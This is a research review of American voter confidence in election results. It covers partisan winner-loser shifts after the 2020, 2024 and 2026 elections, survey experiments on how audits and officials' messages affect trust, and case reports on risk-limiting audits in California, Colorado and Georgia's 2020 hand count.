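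A voter can consistently trust the count of their own ballot more than the national count, either because they believe that officials count well locally and badly elsewhere, or because they worry more about ineligible voters than about miscounting. But if nearly all voters were right to trust the count of their own ballots, the national total would be nearly right too, because it is the sum of those ballots.

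From 2000 to 2016, Republicans' confidence in their own vote fell by an average of 10.8 points per presidential election, and their confidence in the nation's votes fell by 14.9. Democrats' confidence moved up and down a little with their party's fortunes but had no lasting trend. Then the parties split:

| Most confident answer | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, own vote | 44% | 37% |
| Republicans, nation's votes | about 20% | 8% |
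| Democrats, own vote | 62% | 72% |
| Democrats, nation's votes | 29% | 52% |

The partisan gap in confidence about the nation's votes grew from about 9 points to 44, mostly because Democrats became more confident. Americans as a whole were more confident after 2020 than after 2016, so a poll that reported only the average would have shown an improvement.

Supporters of the winning side usually express more confidence than supporters of the losing side, a difference known as the winner-loser gap. Several studies, including Sances and Stewart's from 2015, have found that confidence follows election outcomes. In a tracking poll by *The Economist* and YouGov before Election Day in 2020, 54% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence that the election would be fair. Right after people learned the result, the figure rose to 84% among Democrats and fell to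 25% among Republicans.

Losing was probably only part of the reason. Donald Trump had spent months attacking postal voting, and Stewart found that Republicans were less confident in their state's count if Trump had lost there. Among the states he lost, their confidence was about 15 points lower still where most people had voted by mail.

### The night of the 2024 result

The 2024 presidential election reversed the parties' positions. Clinton (2025), in *Contingent Confidence*, tracked opinion through this change by surveying more than 54,000 registered voters between mid-October and mid-December. Most of the surveys used separate samples taken almost daily, with about 2,000 interviews a day around the election. A panel of 6,000 people answered both before and after the election. About 1,400 other respondents were local election officials, policy makers and school board members.

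The surveys asked how likely it was that votes across the United States were counted accurately, and Clinton classed people as confident if they answered "extremely" or "very" likely. When the television networks projected a Trump victory, Republican confidence immediately rose by 31 points (123%) and Democratic confidence fell by 12 points (16%). These figures imply that confidence went from about 25% to 56% among Republicans and from about 75% to 63% among Democrats. By mid-December there was no statistically detectable difference between the parties, and almost 40% of each still lacked confidence.

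Officials had not adopted new procedures overnight, so if people had been judging the procedures alone, the result should have made little difference to their confidence. Respondents' confidence in their own state's elections changed in much the same way, even though states run their elections differently.

In the panel, 37.5% of Republicans became confident after the election and about 4% stopped being confident. Among Democrats, 17.5% stopped being confident and about 9% became confident. People who felt much warmer towards their own party than towards the other one shifted more, which Clinton takes as a sign of motivated reasoning. Questioning the count may be more comfortable than accepting that most voters disagree with you. The effect was modest, though. People whose gap in warmth was one standard deviation larger shifted about 5 or 6 points more, while Republicans as a group shifted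 by more than 30.

Republican election officials were almost 30 points more confident than other local Republican politicians before the election, and 20 points more confident afterwards. They may have learned from their work that the count is sound, or people who already trusted elections may have been more likely to take the job. Local Democratic elites' confidence hardly changed when their candidate lost.

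Clinton stresses that the surveys cannot separate the effect of the result from the effect of what politicians said about it. Trump alleged cheating in Pennsylvania five days before the election, and Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think U.S. elections are fair* (2025) notes that Republican claims of fraud largely vanished once he had won, so the message changed on the same night as the result. The speed of the shift in confidence suggests that the result drove it, since opinion usually moves more gradually when people are following their leaders. But leaders probably matter too, as Kamala Harris conceded promptly and twice as many Democrats were confident after losing in 2024 as Republicans after losing in 2020.

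Some of the Republican shift may have been reasonable, given what those voters already believed. Suppose a Republican thinks there is a 50% chance that Democrats will rig the count, and that Trump has a 50% chance of winning an honest count but only a 10% chance of winning a rigged one. By Bayes' rule, a Trump victory should raise this voter's belief that the count was honest from 50% to 83%, while a defeat should lower it to 36%. The reasoning is sound, but it means that even when the count is honest, the voter's trust in it depends on who won. An audit can provide evidence that does not depend on the winner in this way.

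Trump supporters trusted elections more after he won in 2024, but still less than Harris supporters did. Good Authority reports on a panel of 6,175 adults in which the share who agreed that American elections are fair rose from 28% to 55% among Trump supporters and fell from 82% to about 74% among Harris supporters. Clinton, by contrast, found that the parties ended up level. The cut-off between confident and doubtful answers does not explain the difference, because Harris supporters were also more likely to strongly agree, by 37% to 11%. The wording of the questions may explain it, since someone can think that officials counted the votes accurately in an unfair election.

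### After the 2026 midterms

Before the 2026 midterms, 55% of Democratic voters were confident that officials would count the votes accurately, down from 75% in 2022, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026). Trump had been trying to expand federal authority over elections, and one Democrat told the reporter he feared that Republicans would intimidate voters or seize ballots. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Republicans think there will be enough voter fraud* (2026) found that two-thirds of Republicans expected fraud to determine who controlled Congress.

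Democrats' confidence in elections recovered after they won control of Congress. States United Democracy Center's *Survey*, published in December 2026, questioned the same 1,222 Americans just before and just after the election. The share of Democrats who were confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. Among Republicans, the share with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%, which could be partly chance in a panel of that size. Democrats may have been pleased to win, or relieved that the interference they feared had not stopped them from winning, but asking the same people twice does not show which explanation is right.

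Pew's larger survey of 7,692 voters found a wide gap, which depended on the kind of vote:

| At least somewhat confident, or rating the election at least somewhat well run | Voted Democratic for the House | Voted Republican for the House |
|---|---|---|
| Own vote | 98% | 81% |
| Votes at polling places nationwide | 97% | 76% |
| Postal votes nationwide | 94% | 44% |
| Running of the election nationwide | 97% | 63% |

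Defeat alone does not explain the doubts about postal votes. After the 2022 midterms, 41% of Republican voters were confident in the postal count, almost the same as in 2026, although their party had won the House in 2022 (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026, *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory*). People who vote by post do not seem especially worried about their own ballots. In 2026, 91% were confident in the count of their own vote, compared with 90% of in-person voters. These figures combine the parties, so they could hide some doubt among Republicans who voted by post.

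### Do better-run elections earn more confidence?

Election quality may still affect confidence despite the winner-loser gap, because a well-run election might reassure the losers more than a badly run one. *County Election Administration Promotes Voter Confidence in US Elections for Election Losers* (Ritter, 2026) tested this using an index of election administration in more than 3,000 American counties and county equivalents. The index combines 19 measures into a score from 0 to 100. The measures include how many postal ballots officials reject, how long voters wait, how many ballots go uncounted and whether the state requires audits. Ritter matched the scores to more than 50,000 survey responses from five elections between 2012 and 2022.

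Residents of the best-run counties were slightly more confident in the count of their own vote. With other factors held at their averages, Ritter's model predicts that 67.0% of residents would be very confident if their county had the lowest quality score and 71.7% if it had the highest. Few counties are near either extreme, and a typical difference in quality between counties changes the predicted share by less than one percentage point. Election quality had no statistically significant overall effect on confidence in county, state or national counts.

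The results look stronger when Ritter separates winners from losers. The table gives the predicted share who were very confident, comparing people whose party had won their state's previous Senate race with everyone else:

| Count | Losers, lowest-scoring county | Losers, highest-scoring county | Winners, lowest-scoring county | Winners, highest-scoring county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own vote | 63% | 71% | 75% | 73% |
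| State | 43% | 45% | 64% | 50% |
| Nation | 22% | 28–29% | 40% | 28–29% |

Ritter concludes that good administration helps to close the gap between winners and losers. For confidence in people's own votes, this is mainly because losers are more confident where elections are better run. For state votes, the gap shrinks from about 21 points to 5, mostly because winners are less confident in better-run counties. That is hardly a success, because if the scores reflect soundness, winners are less confident where elections are sounder. Ritter suggests that winners may dislike good administration because it makes voting easier for their opponents, but leaves this for later research to test.

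The way Ritter defines winners makes these figures less certain. Independents count as losers, although they may lack confidence for reasons unrelated to losing. Ritter also uses the last election before the survey year, so a Republican in a state that Trump carried in 2016 counts as a winner in the 2020 survey, even if Trump had just lost that state. For presidential elections, the supposed winners were less confident in the national count than the losers, by 24% to 32%.

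Other research on election quality is mixed. Ritter cites a 2015 study by Bowler, Brunell, Donovan and Gronke, which found that people in states with better-run elections were more likely to think elections are fair. But *Causes and Consequences of Confidence in Democratic Elections* (Donovan and Bowler, 2026), which reviews recent work, reports that DeRagon and Tolbert found no link between a state's election performance and confidence in its elections.

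Changing the rules seems to affect voters' confidence even less than running elections well does. Stewart cites research by Bowler and Donovan suggesting that institutional reform has little effect on whether citizens think elections are clean, in the United States or elsewhere. Laws that require voters to show photo ID are a good test, because supporters often argue that they raise confidence. When the Supreme Court upheld Indiana's law, Justice John Paul Stevens accepted public confidence as a legitimate reason for it. Later studies have consistently found that photo ID laws do not increase voter confidence.

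One reason may be that many people don't know which rules their state has. Another may be that campaigns for such laws remind people of fraud. Stewart observes that the many bills to restrict voting in 2021 gave legislators a chance to repeat claims about fraud, many of them unfounded, long after the 2020 election would normally have left the news. A law can reassure some voters while the campaign for it alarms others. Surveys of confidence don't measure whether photo ID laws prevent fraud.

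### Comparisons between countries

Election quality varies more between countries than between American counties, so international data should make any link between quality and voters' confidence easier to see. Norris matched public opinion with independent indicators of election performance in almost 100 country-years (one country in one year). She treats public judgments as broadly accurate where they agree with the independent evidence. She also examines whether education, media use and the information available in a society affect how often people misjudge elections, and she emphasises access to information in her conclusions.

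Donovan and Bowler compared confidence in elections across 38 democracies using the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Confidence had a correlation of 0.47 with experts' ratings of electoral integrity, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ratings therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in confidence between countries (0.47 squared is about 0.22). Confidence had a correlation of 0.56 with a measure of clean government. Both relationships weaken when researchers include every country in the survey, perhaps because citizens of authoritarian states often trust manipulated elections, as Norris's Russian example suggests.

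Six of the countries in their review show how loosely public opinion can fit the experts' ratings:

| Country | Experts' rating of electoral integrity | People who say votes are often counted fairly |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 84 | 95% |
| Italy | 72 | 71% |
| Austria | 71 | 90% |
| Brazil | 70 | 46% |
| United States | 54 | 78% |
| Mexico | 53 | 33% |

Brazil's expert rating is 16 points higher than that of the United States, but Brazilians are much less likely to think the count is fair. This doesn't necessarily mean that either public is misjudging the count, because the experts rate the whole contest, including matters such as media coverage, and a country can count votes accurately after a very unequal campaign. In the same survey, 65% of Americans said that rich people often buy elections, so Americans may agree with the experts about money in politics and still be right to trust the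 count.

General discontent also affects the answers, and election offices can do little about it. Donovan and Bowler found that people with little confidence in elections tend to have less confidence in banks, television, universities and even charities.

### What correlations can establish

The 2024 surveys compare confidence in the same electoral system before and after a result. Confidence changed sharply while procedures stayed the same, so procedures cannot be its only cause. Comparisons between counties or countries are harder to interpret. A rich county can afford better election equipment, and its residents may be more trusting for other reasons. Ritter adjusts for income and several other differences, but no survey measures them all. Voters who trust their election office may also be more willing to fund it, so trust could lead to better equipment rather than result from it.

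Weak correlations do not prove that voters would overlook a bad count, either. Average confidence in a group of counties equals confidence in unsound counts plus tracking, $T$, multiplied by the share of counts that are sound. If $T$ is the same everywhere, then for two groups of counties:

$$\text{difference in confidence} = T \times \text{difference in the share of sound counts}$$

Suppose that 99.5% of counts are sound in well-run counties and 98.5% in badly run ones. Even if voters were 40 points more likely to be confident in a sound count than in an unsound one, confidence would differ between the two groups of counties by only 0.4 of a point, which an ordinary survey could not detect. Ritter's index makes the difference even harder to detect, because none of its 19 measures is of whether the reported winner actually won.

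The surveys can, however, put an upper limit on tracking. Tracking is confidence in sound elections minus confidence in unsound ones, so it cannot exceed confidence in sound elections. Official bodies at every level upheld the 2020 result on good evidence, but only 25% of Republicans had much confidence that the election had been fair. By that measure, tracking was at most 25 points among Republicans and 84 points among Democrats. The Democrats' actual figure could be far lower, because nobody knows how many of them would have been just as confident in a faulty count that made Joe Biden president.

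## Survey experiments: which features of an election audit change confidence

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of audits on confidence, which comparisons between counties or countries cannot do. Researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of an election, then compare how much confidence each group has in it. Any difference too large to be chance must come from the descriptions. However, respondents usually have no stake in the election, and they judge it moments after reading about it.

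### Hearing that an audit took place

Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, ran several such experiments on 2,000 Americans. Respondents knew little about audits, and about half said they did not know how many states conduct them. Most Republicans thought that officials miscount more than 5% of ballots, while most Democrats put the figure below 1%. Yet both groups held similar views of audits, and a large majority of respondents agreed that audits effectively detect counting errors.

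In the first experiment, everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. A control group read nothing else, and three other groups also read about audits. Respondents then rated their confidence that the candidate with the most votes had won.

| What the group read about audits | Change in confidence, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Audits took place and none changed the outcome | +0.005 |
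| The same, but one state found a 0.02% difference in the vote count | +0.060 |
| The same, but one state found a 1% difference in the vote count | +0.055 |

Hearing only that audits took place had no significant effect. Hearing the size of the discrepancy had a small but significant effect, about a sixth of a standard deviation. No group differed significantly from the control group on separate questions about whether the election was accurate and secure and whether officials had counted votes as voters intended.

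Even the small effects are fragile. Only two of the nine comparisons (three groups on three questions) were significant, and both only just passed the usual threshold. The effect of the 1% discrepancy shrinks to 0.034 and is no longer significant if the analysis includes people who were not paying attention.

The null result for merely mentioning an audit is also inconclusive. All respondents, including the control group, first read a short text explaining that audits confirm results by checking the count. Nobody told the control group that this election had not been audited, so some of them may have assumed there was an audit. Jaffe and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Traugott and Conrad in which telling voters about audits raised their trust.

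Surprisingly, people found an audit more reassuring when it turned up an error, perhaps because an exact figure makes people think somebody really checked. Most of the effect of the 1% discrepancy came from independents, whose confidence rose by 0.216, compared with about 0.02 for Democrats and 0.03 for Republicans.

A 1% discrepancy would be a very bad result in a real audit. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez et al., 2025) found that audits shifted the net presidential count by about 0.007%. An error 140 times as large could reverse the result in a close state, but respondents reacted to it much as they did to 0.02%. Their reaction was reasonable if they believed the statement that no audit had changed the outcome, but it would be less reasonable as a judgment of how well the state counts votes.

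### Choosing between two counties

Jaffe and colleagues also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Respondents saw three pairs of invented counties and picked the county in each pair whose election result they trusted more. The counties differed in six ways: who the auditors were, how many ballots they checked, how many discrepancies they found, what happened to their findings, which party won and which office was at stake. If a feature made no difference, respondents would choose counties with that feature about half the time.

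Respondents' choices depended most on whether and how a county released its audit results. They favoured counties that posted the results publicly and, to a lesser degree, those that gave them to the media. They were least likely to choose counties that kept the results from the public. They also preferred audits of 10% of the ballots to audits of 1%, and audits conducted by an outside contractor to those conducted by state or local officials.

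The number of discrepancies had no consistent effect on confidence. Respondents had slightly more confidence than average in counties whose audit found 10 discrepancies, and about average confidence in those with 0 or 100. Jaffe and colleagues consider this rational, since a few miscounted votes do not matter if the right candidate won. But respondents were not told the margin of victory, so they could not tell whether 100 discrepancies were trivial or alarming. The researchers also say that findings matter little only "so long as the audit does not uncover exceptionally large errors".

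The preference for contractors was strong among Republicans and independents, but Democrats trusted contractors less than officials. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this difference to the reviews of the 2020 vote in Arizona and Wisconsin, for which Republican legislators had hired outsiders. Respondents of both parties were also more likely to trust a county if their own party had won there. These partisan effects cancelled out in the full sample, so the winner's party appeared not to matter.

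A revised version of the study, *Trust in the Count*, is forthcoming in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, according to co-author Loffredo's website. According to its abstract, the findings support the expectation that audits increase trust. The 2023 results support the narrower claim that some kinds of audit reassure people more than others.

### When people learn the sample size

The smallest audit in that conjoint experiment covered 1% of ballots. In a large election, a risk-limiting audit often needs far fewer ballots. Dalela and colleagues tested how people react to such numbers. In March 2021, they recruited 105 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant read about an invented election with about 3 million voters and a winning margin of up to 20%.

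After participants learned that officials would check a sample of ballots, and that the sample's size depended on the margin, 70% thought the audit would strengthen their confidence in the result. The researchers then asked them for the minimum number of ballots the auditors should check, before telling them the number the method required and that the auditors would be 99% certain of the outcome. The share who thought the audit would strengthen their confidence fell to 44%, and the share who disagreed rose from 17% to 45%.

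The median participant wanted auditors to check 6.9% of the ballots, or about 207,000. The method required between 51 and 2,372 (0.0016% to 0.08%). Of the 83 people who gave a usable number, only five named one as low as the method required, and 12 wanted a full recount. Almost everyone whose final view was negative said the sample was too small. A few took the small sample as a sign that the officials were not making a serious effort.

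Republicans' support for the audit fell the most, from 20 of 23 people to 9, while Democrats' support fell from 33 of 50 to 25. Republicans had also been the most supportive of audits in general, with 61% in favour of one if their candidate lost, compared with 30% of Democrats. So the group that most wanted an audit may also be the hardest to satisfy with a small one, although 23 people are too few to be sure.

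The size of the overall drop is also uncertain, because the study had no control group. The survey asked participants for a number of ballots before revealing the actual sample size. Someone who has just proposed 200,000 ballots may find 500 too few, while someone who had never thought about the number might not have minded. A better experiment would reveal the sample size to half the participants without first asking them for a number. The participants were also younger and better educated than the general population.

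Still, the complaint is understandable, because people judge a sample by its share of the ballots. That share has almost no bearing on how many ballots the auditors need, so a statistically sufficient sample can look absurdly small, especially after a landslide.

### Showing people the audit

Officials can also show voters how an audit works and what it found. The Elections Group, a firm that advises election offices, tested this with academic partners just before the 2024 presidential election. More than 6,000 Americans saw either a visual summary of a real audit in one jurisdiction or a graphic about recycling. Some versions of the summary explained the audit's process, some gave its results and some did both.

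The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports that every version of the summary raised confidence in that jurisdiction's elections, but none raised confidence in elections in the respondent's own area, state or country. The most effective version broke the process into simple steps, and the least effective focused on the results. Independents again responded more than Democrats or Republicans. The firm published these as initial findings, without effect sizes, and offers the summaries as templates for election offices.

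The local effect is somewhat encouraging. An audit in one county is evidence about that county's count but little evidence about counts elsewhere, so respondents drew roughly the right conclusion. However, this also means an election office cannot repair national confidence by publicising its own audit. It is less encouraging that information about the audit process raised confidence more than information about the results, because a county could follow the same steps and find serious errors.

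Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, compared two ways of presenting audit results in a survey of 2,439 Florida voters. One group saw their own county's audit report. Another used an interactive dashboard from Leon County, which shows audit results alongside ballot images edited to protect privacy. A control group saw neither. The researchers conclude that viewing audits can increase confidence, that the format matters, and that interactive dashboards show promise. They note that election offices that use audit results tend to publish either dense tables or very little.

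Unlike a summary, a dashboard with ballot images also lets suspicious voters look for mistakes. Few will, but a losing candidate's supporters might, and officials who expect such scrutiny have a reason to be careful.

### Messages from election officials

Most experiments on officials' messages concern election security in general, of which audits are only one part. Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026) report three such experiments, which they designed with election offices, in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*.

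One experiment used a television interview in which Stephen Richer, then the recorder of Maricopa County, Arizona, explained how the county protects its elections. Richer also recorded a public service advertisement with nearly the same wording. In a national sample of 4,538 people, the interview raised trust in Maricopa's count by 0.271 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the advertisement raised it by 0.267, compared with a car commercial, while trust in other elections barely changed.

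In another experiment, people watched a video about election safeguards, either the federal Election Assistance Commission's version or one branded for California, Idaho or Iowa. Trust in a state's count was 0.156 points higher among people who saw that state's version. Voters may trust state officials more than federal ones, or they may have found a video about Idaho, for example, more relevant to a question about Idaho. A state's residents responded no more strongly to its video than other people did.

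The last experiment tested materials for a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. Three posters had no detectable effect. The Elections Group's visual summaries, which were also static, had worked, perhaps because they contained real data from a particular audit. Two videos about Contra Costa County did better than the posters. A short one, which told viewers that officials check each vote four times, raised trust by 0.17. The other mentioned some of the same protections and quickly listed dozens more, for a total of 48. It raised trust by only 0.08, although a county with 48 safeguards is presumably better protected than one with four.

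These effects may not last. *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections* (Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues) found that security videos increased trust even when viewers then saw unverified claims of fraud, but the gain had not lasted when viewers were tested again a week later. An election office that relies on videos would therefore have to keep showing them to voters, who can choose not to watch.

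Tours may leave a stronger impression. In Maricopa County, visitors spend about two hours seeing the ballot vault and the counting centre and asking officials questions. UC San Diego's *How to Build Trust in Elections*, a collection of research summaries, reports that tours can increase participants' trust, especially among those who arrive more skeptical. But a county can give tours to only a small fraction of its voters, and the most hostile may never come.

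Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues reviewed the research up to 2023 in *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System*. They expect officials' messages to have a small average effect, and they think confidence is easier to damage than to build. A study of officials' social media posts around the 2022 midterms found little evidence that messages meant to build trust had raised confidence in the count. One experiment found that statements from several Republican politicians vouching for the 2020 result helped, but another found that such statements from Arnold Schwarzenegger and Mitch McConnell did not.

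The review is equally cautious about improving security to raise confidence. Voters see almost nothing of election administration, and news organisations report on the county that made a mistake and ignore the thousands that did not. Better procedures may still help indirectly by leaving losing candidates fewer mistakes to exploit. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues advise officials first to do no harm, and to test messages in randomised trials with real voters before relying on them.

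### Larger samples, better explanations

The features that reassure people overlap only partly with those that make an audit accurate. Publishing the findings lets outsiders catch mistakes, though it does not itself correct any votes. An outside contractor may be more independent than the election office, but may also be a partisan with no experience of counting ballots. The conjoint experiment did not vary some of the features that determine whether an audit would catch a wrong winner, such as whether auditors chose the ballots at random, whether anyone could have tampered with them, and whether a sample that cast doubt on the result would lead to a full count.

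Dalela and colleagues suggest auditing more ballots than the method requires, to bring the sample closer to what voters expect. The extra ballots also reduce the chance of missing a wrong outcome. In an audit that compares ballots with the machine's own records and finds no mismatches, doubling the sample roughly squares that chance, so a 1% risk becomes about 0.01%. Adding more ballots after that reduces the risk very little.

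Meeting voters' expectations would require far more than doubling the sample. At Appel and Stark's estimate of two minutes per ballot, checking the 207,000 ballots the median participant expected would take 6,900 hours, compared with at most 79 hours for the samples in the study. A modest increase might not help, because the loss of confidence was not significantly related to whether participants were told a sample size near 51 or near 2,372. The money for larger samples could instead be spent on guarding the ballots and accounting for all of them, without which even a huge sample would be weak evidence. Large samples in rich counties could also make adequate audits elsewhere look negligent.

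Their other proposal is to replace one large audit with many local ones. Suppose a state has 50 counties, each reporting a 55-45 result. A single statewide comparison audit with a 1% risk limit would need about 100 ballots. Each county audit would need about as many, or about 5,000 in all. That is less than 0.2% of the ballots in an election with 3 million voters, and each community would see its own officials checking its own votes. But a county with a nearly tied vote would need a very large sample, even if the statewide result was not close.

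Verified Voting, an American group that campaigns for election audits, held eight focus groups in four swing states and surveyed 800 likely voters in early 2024. Its *Bridging the knowledge gap* (2026) reports that voters knew little or nothing about how their election systems work but broadly supported risk-limiting audits once they had learned about them. A handout from the group urging states to adopt such audits (Verified Voting, 2025) reports that 61% wanted them in their state and 14% did not.

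However, people can support a type of audit without believing a particular result. Most of Dalela and colleagues' participants also liked the audit when they had only a general description, but many changed their minds when they heard how many ballots it would check. A useful experiment would tell everyone the number, explain to only some of them why a few hundred ballots can be enough, and test whether the explanation prevents the loss of confidence. The explanation would have to be short, given how the video about 48 safeguards performed.

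Voters might also accept a sample size on somebody else's authority. Most of Dalela and colleagues' participants said they would be more confident if the sample size came from a method in an openly available scientific paper, independent experts or an agreement among all the parties in the election. An agreement before polling day takes few resources and makes it harder for the loser to complain afterwards. But an agreement on a sample that is too small would be just as reassuring to voters.

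The easiest option would be to publicise the audit without its sample size. This would probably work until an opponent found the number and presented it as a secret. It would also withhold information that outsiders need to check the audit, and respondents in the conjoint experiment disliked concealment more than any other feature.

### Would people notice a bad audit?

Almost all these experiments describe a sound audit of a sound election and test ways to make people more confident in it. They therefore address only half of the question of whether confidence tracks actual integrity, because they do not show whether a video that raises trust in an accurate count would raise it just as much in an inaccurate one.

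The conjoint experiment offers a little evidence that people can tell better audits from worse ones, since respondents rated counties lower for hiding the findings. But it did not include a plainly defective audit, such as one where officials chose which ballots to check themselves, or where the auditors found that the reported winner was wrong and stopped there.

The closest study to a test of a bad audit is an undergraduate thesis from Emory University, *Post-Election Audits and Voter Confidence in Election Results* (Gerenday 2022). Gerenday randomly assigned people in a national survey to read about different kinds of audit, including partisan ones. Reading about partisan audits lowered confidence in election results among Democrats and among people whose candidate had won their state. Reading about nonpartisan audits also lowered confidence in these groups, though not significantly. Gerenday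 suspects that some voters had come to see audits as a way for the losing party to overturn a result.

Those voters may have been right to distrust a partisan audit, but that did not justify their loss of confidence in the election. A worthless audit provides no evidence about the count, so it should leave people about as confident in the result as before. If a biased review can make voters doubt an accurate result, a party can discredit an election by commissioning one. The danger is greater if voters cannot recognise such a review, and CDT warns that sham reviews can look very much like good audits.

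A proper test would vary the quality of the audit and the accuracy of the count separately. Some participants would read about a random sample and securely stored ballots, and others about broken seals or a sample that officials chose for convenience. Within each group, the audit would either support the reported winner or give strong reason to doubt the result. Participants' confidence should rise or fall with the findings of a good audit but hardly change after a bad one. Case and colleagues plan to study part of this question, namely whether the quality of an audit report changes its effect.

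Researchers have an ethical reason to avoid such scenarios. Jaffe and colleagues kept their presidential example close to what they considered realistic so as not to mislead people about the accuracy of real elections. For another question, they invented a contest between "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", with no date, place or office, so they felt free to describe an audit that changed the count by half the winning margin. An invented contest would also let them describe a dishonest audit without casting doubt on a real one.

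## Case reports: real and irregular audits in actual elections

Actual elections have had both real and irregular audits, which a survey experiment would have to invent. Some auditors set their rules in advance and followed them, while others kept looking for fraud until someone stopped them.

### The first pilots

Three California counties ran four audits in 2008, each with a risk limit of 25%. Hall and colleagues chose this loose limit to keep the work manageable while they tested their methods. All four audits upheld the reported result.

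| Contest | Ballots cast | Margin | Ballots audited | Cost of the hand count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin County, Measure A | 6,157 | 5.1% | 4,336 | $1,501 |
| Yolo County, Measure W | 36,418 | 51.4% | 2,585 | Mostly volunteers |
| Marin County, Measure B | 121,295 | 19.1% | 3,347 | $1,723 |
| Santa Cruz County supervisor | 26,655 | 9.6% | 7,105 | $3,248 |

Measure A, a school tax, shows where the 25% came from. The tax needed two-thirds of the vote and passed with 298 votes to spare. The auditors set aside the provisional ballots and one tiny precinct, and assumed that errors there had inflated the margin by the maximum possible 195 votes. That left 103 votes, which errors in a single batch of ballots could account for. They then hand-counted six of the eight polling-place batches and six of the eight postal batches. If exactly one batch was bad, the chance of leaving it out was two in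 eight, or 25%. No batch they counted was off by more than four votes, so they stopped, having checked about three-quarters of the valid ballots.

Counting the ballots was easier than getting usable data from the counties' election software. The software exported results with misaligned columns and repeated headers, and the researchers spent hours repairing the files or retyping them. For Measure B, it could not report the votes in a single deck of postal ballots, so staff had to delete all the other decks from a copy of the database and print a report, once for each deck. In Santa Cruz, the hand counters included provisional ballots that the reported totals had left out. The researchers treated every resulting difference as an error, and the evidence was still strong enough to stop the audit. They concluded in 2009 that it was too early to recommend such audits for many contests at once.

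Boulder County, Colorado, also ran what its designer called a risk-limiting audit in 2008. If a local result was wrong, the audit had a good chance of finding at least one error, provided that no batch contained too many errors. The auditors did find errors in some contests, but the plan had no rule for what to do next, so they were not required to count further. Hall and colleagues therefore reject the label "risk-limiting". Nobody in Boulder seems to have been trying to fool anyone, but even a careful, well-meant audit can be unable to correct a wrong result.

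### Colorado goes statewide

In 2009, Colorado passed a law requiring every county to run risk-limiting audits by 2014. Hall and colleagues found a loophole in it. The law defined a wrong outcome as one that a "full recount" would contradict, but did not require the recount to be done by hand. The state missed its deadline and held its first statewide audit in 2017.

Other states followed slowly. By about 2023, fifteen states used risk-limiting audits in some form, but that number includes states that only allowed them or were trying them out. All but five states required some check of the count, often still of a fixed percentage of precincts or machines.

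Even in Colorado, officials have overstated what the audits can show. Stark (2024) notes in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* that the state audits two contests in each jurisdiction, but its website cited the audit as a reason to be confident in official election results generally. A sound audit of the governor's race is no evidence that the right person won an unaudited race for sheriff.

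### Georgia counts five million ballots by hand

In September 2020, Georgia's election board adopted a rule that required an audit with a 10% risk limit after the November election. The rule let the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, pick the contest, and he chose the presidential race, which Joe Biden led by 0.3%. Because the margin was so small, auditing a sample would have meant finding about 1.5 million particular ballots, so it was quicker to count all 5 million. One of the state's Senate races would have needed only about 1,900. These figures come from the Carter Center's *The Georgia Risk-Limiting Audit/Hand Tally* (2020). The center, which usually observes elections abroad, sent 52 monitors to 25 of Georgia's 159 counties. The center also defends the full count on political grounds, since hardly anyone had explained sampling to the public.

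Counties had less than 48 hours to prepare. The hand count gave Biden 2,475,141 votes and Donald Trump 2,462,857, a lead of 12,284. According to the *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) by VotingWorks, the nonprofit that supplied the audit software, the total differed from the machine count by about 0.1% and the margin by about 0.01%. Four counties found votes they had not counted, including about 2,600 in Floyd County, and dealt with them before the state certified the result. A machine recount later put Biden's final lead at 11,779.

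Raffensperger's office presented Georgia's audit as proof that the new voting system had counted accurately. Stewart agrees that the state used it to demonstrate that its tally was correct. The Carter Center calls it a risk-limiting audit with a risk limit of zero, because a full hand count involves no sampling.

Stark disagrees because Georgia had not ruled out missing ballots, ballots that did not record what voters chose, or mistakes in adding up the tallies. All in-person voters used ballot-marking devices, so no audit could support Raffensperger's statement that "no votes were flipped". The close match between the hand and machine counts may ease concerns about the scanners. The Carter Center suggests it should also ease concerns about the devices, but a hand count cannot detect a misprinted ballot.

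The audit's count was also incomplete. In Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, counting teams filled in 1,927 tally sheets, but the audit's spreadsheet has only 1,916 rows for the county. Stark identified eleven sheets missing from the spreadsheet, with 1,582 votes for Trump and 2,288 for Biden. The Carter Center's monitors observed the likely cause, though not the omissions themselves. Two people were supposed to check each entry against the sheet, but more often one read the numbers aloud while the other typed.

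Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over Georgia's voting machines identified 2,871 Fulton ballots that they said the county had scanned two or three times in the machine recount. Stark checked a random sample of 100 of the hand-marked ones and confirmed the claim for 98.

None of this suggests that Trump won. Adding the eleven missing sheets would have increased Biden's lead in the hand count by 706. The repeated scans amount to about 3,250 extra votes. If those split like the rest of Fulton County, they added roughly 1,500 votes to Biden's lead in the recount, far fewer than his statewide margin of 11,779. Stark replies that these are only the errors people have found. Without a trustworthy inventory of the ballots, nobody can say how many other errors there were, in Fulton or elsewhere. He says the counts are not evidence for the reported outcome, though he sees no evidence that it was wrong.

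That last judgment seems too strong if the question is which result is more likely. Thousands of people read the paper ballots in 159 counties, usually with both parties watching, and their totals came very close to the machines'. A false win for Biden would require a large error shared by both counts. Still, Stark is right that the audit could not put a number on that risk, so it could not support the claim of "a risk limit of zero".

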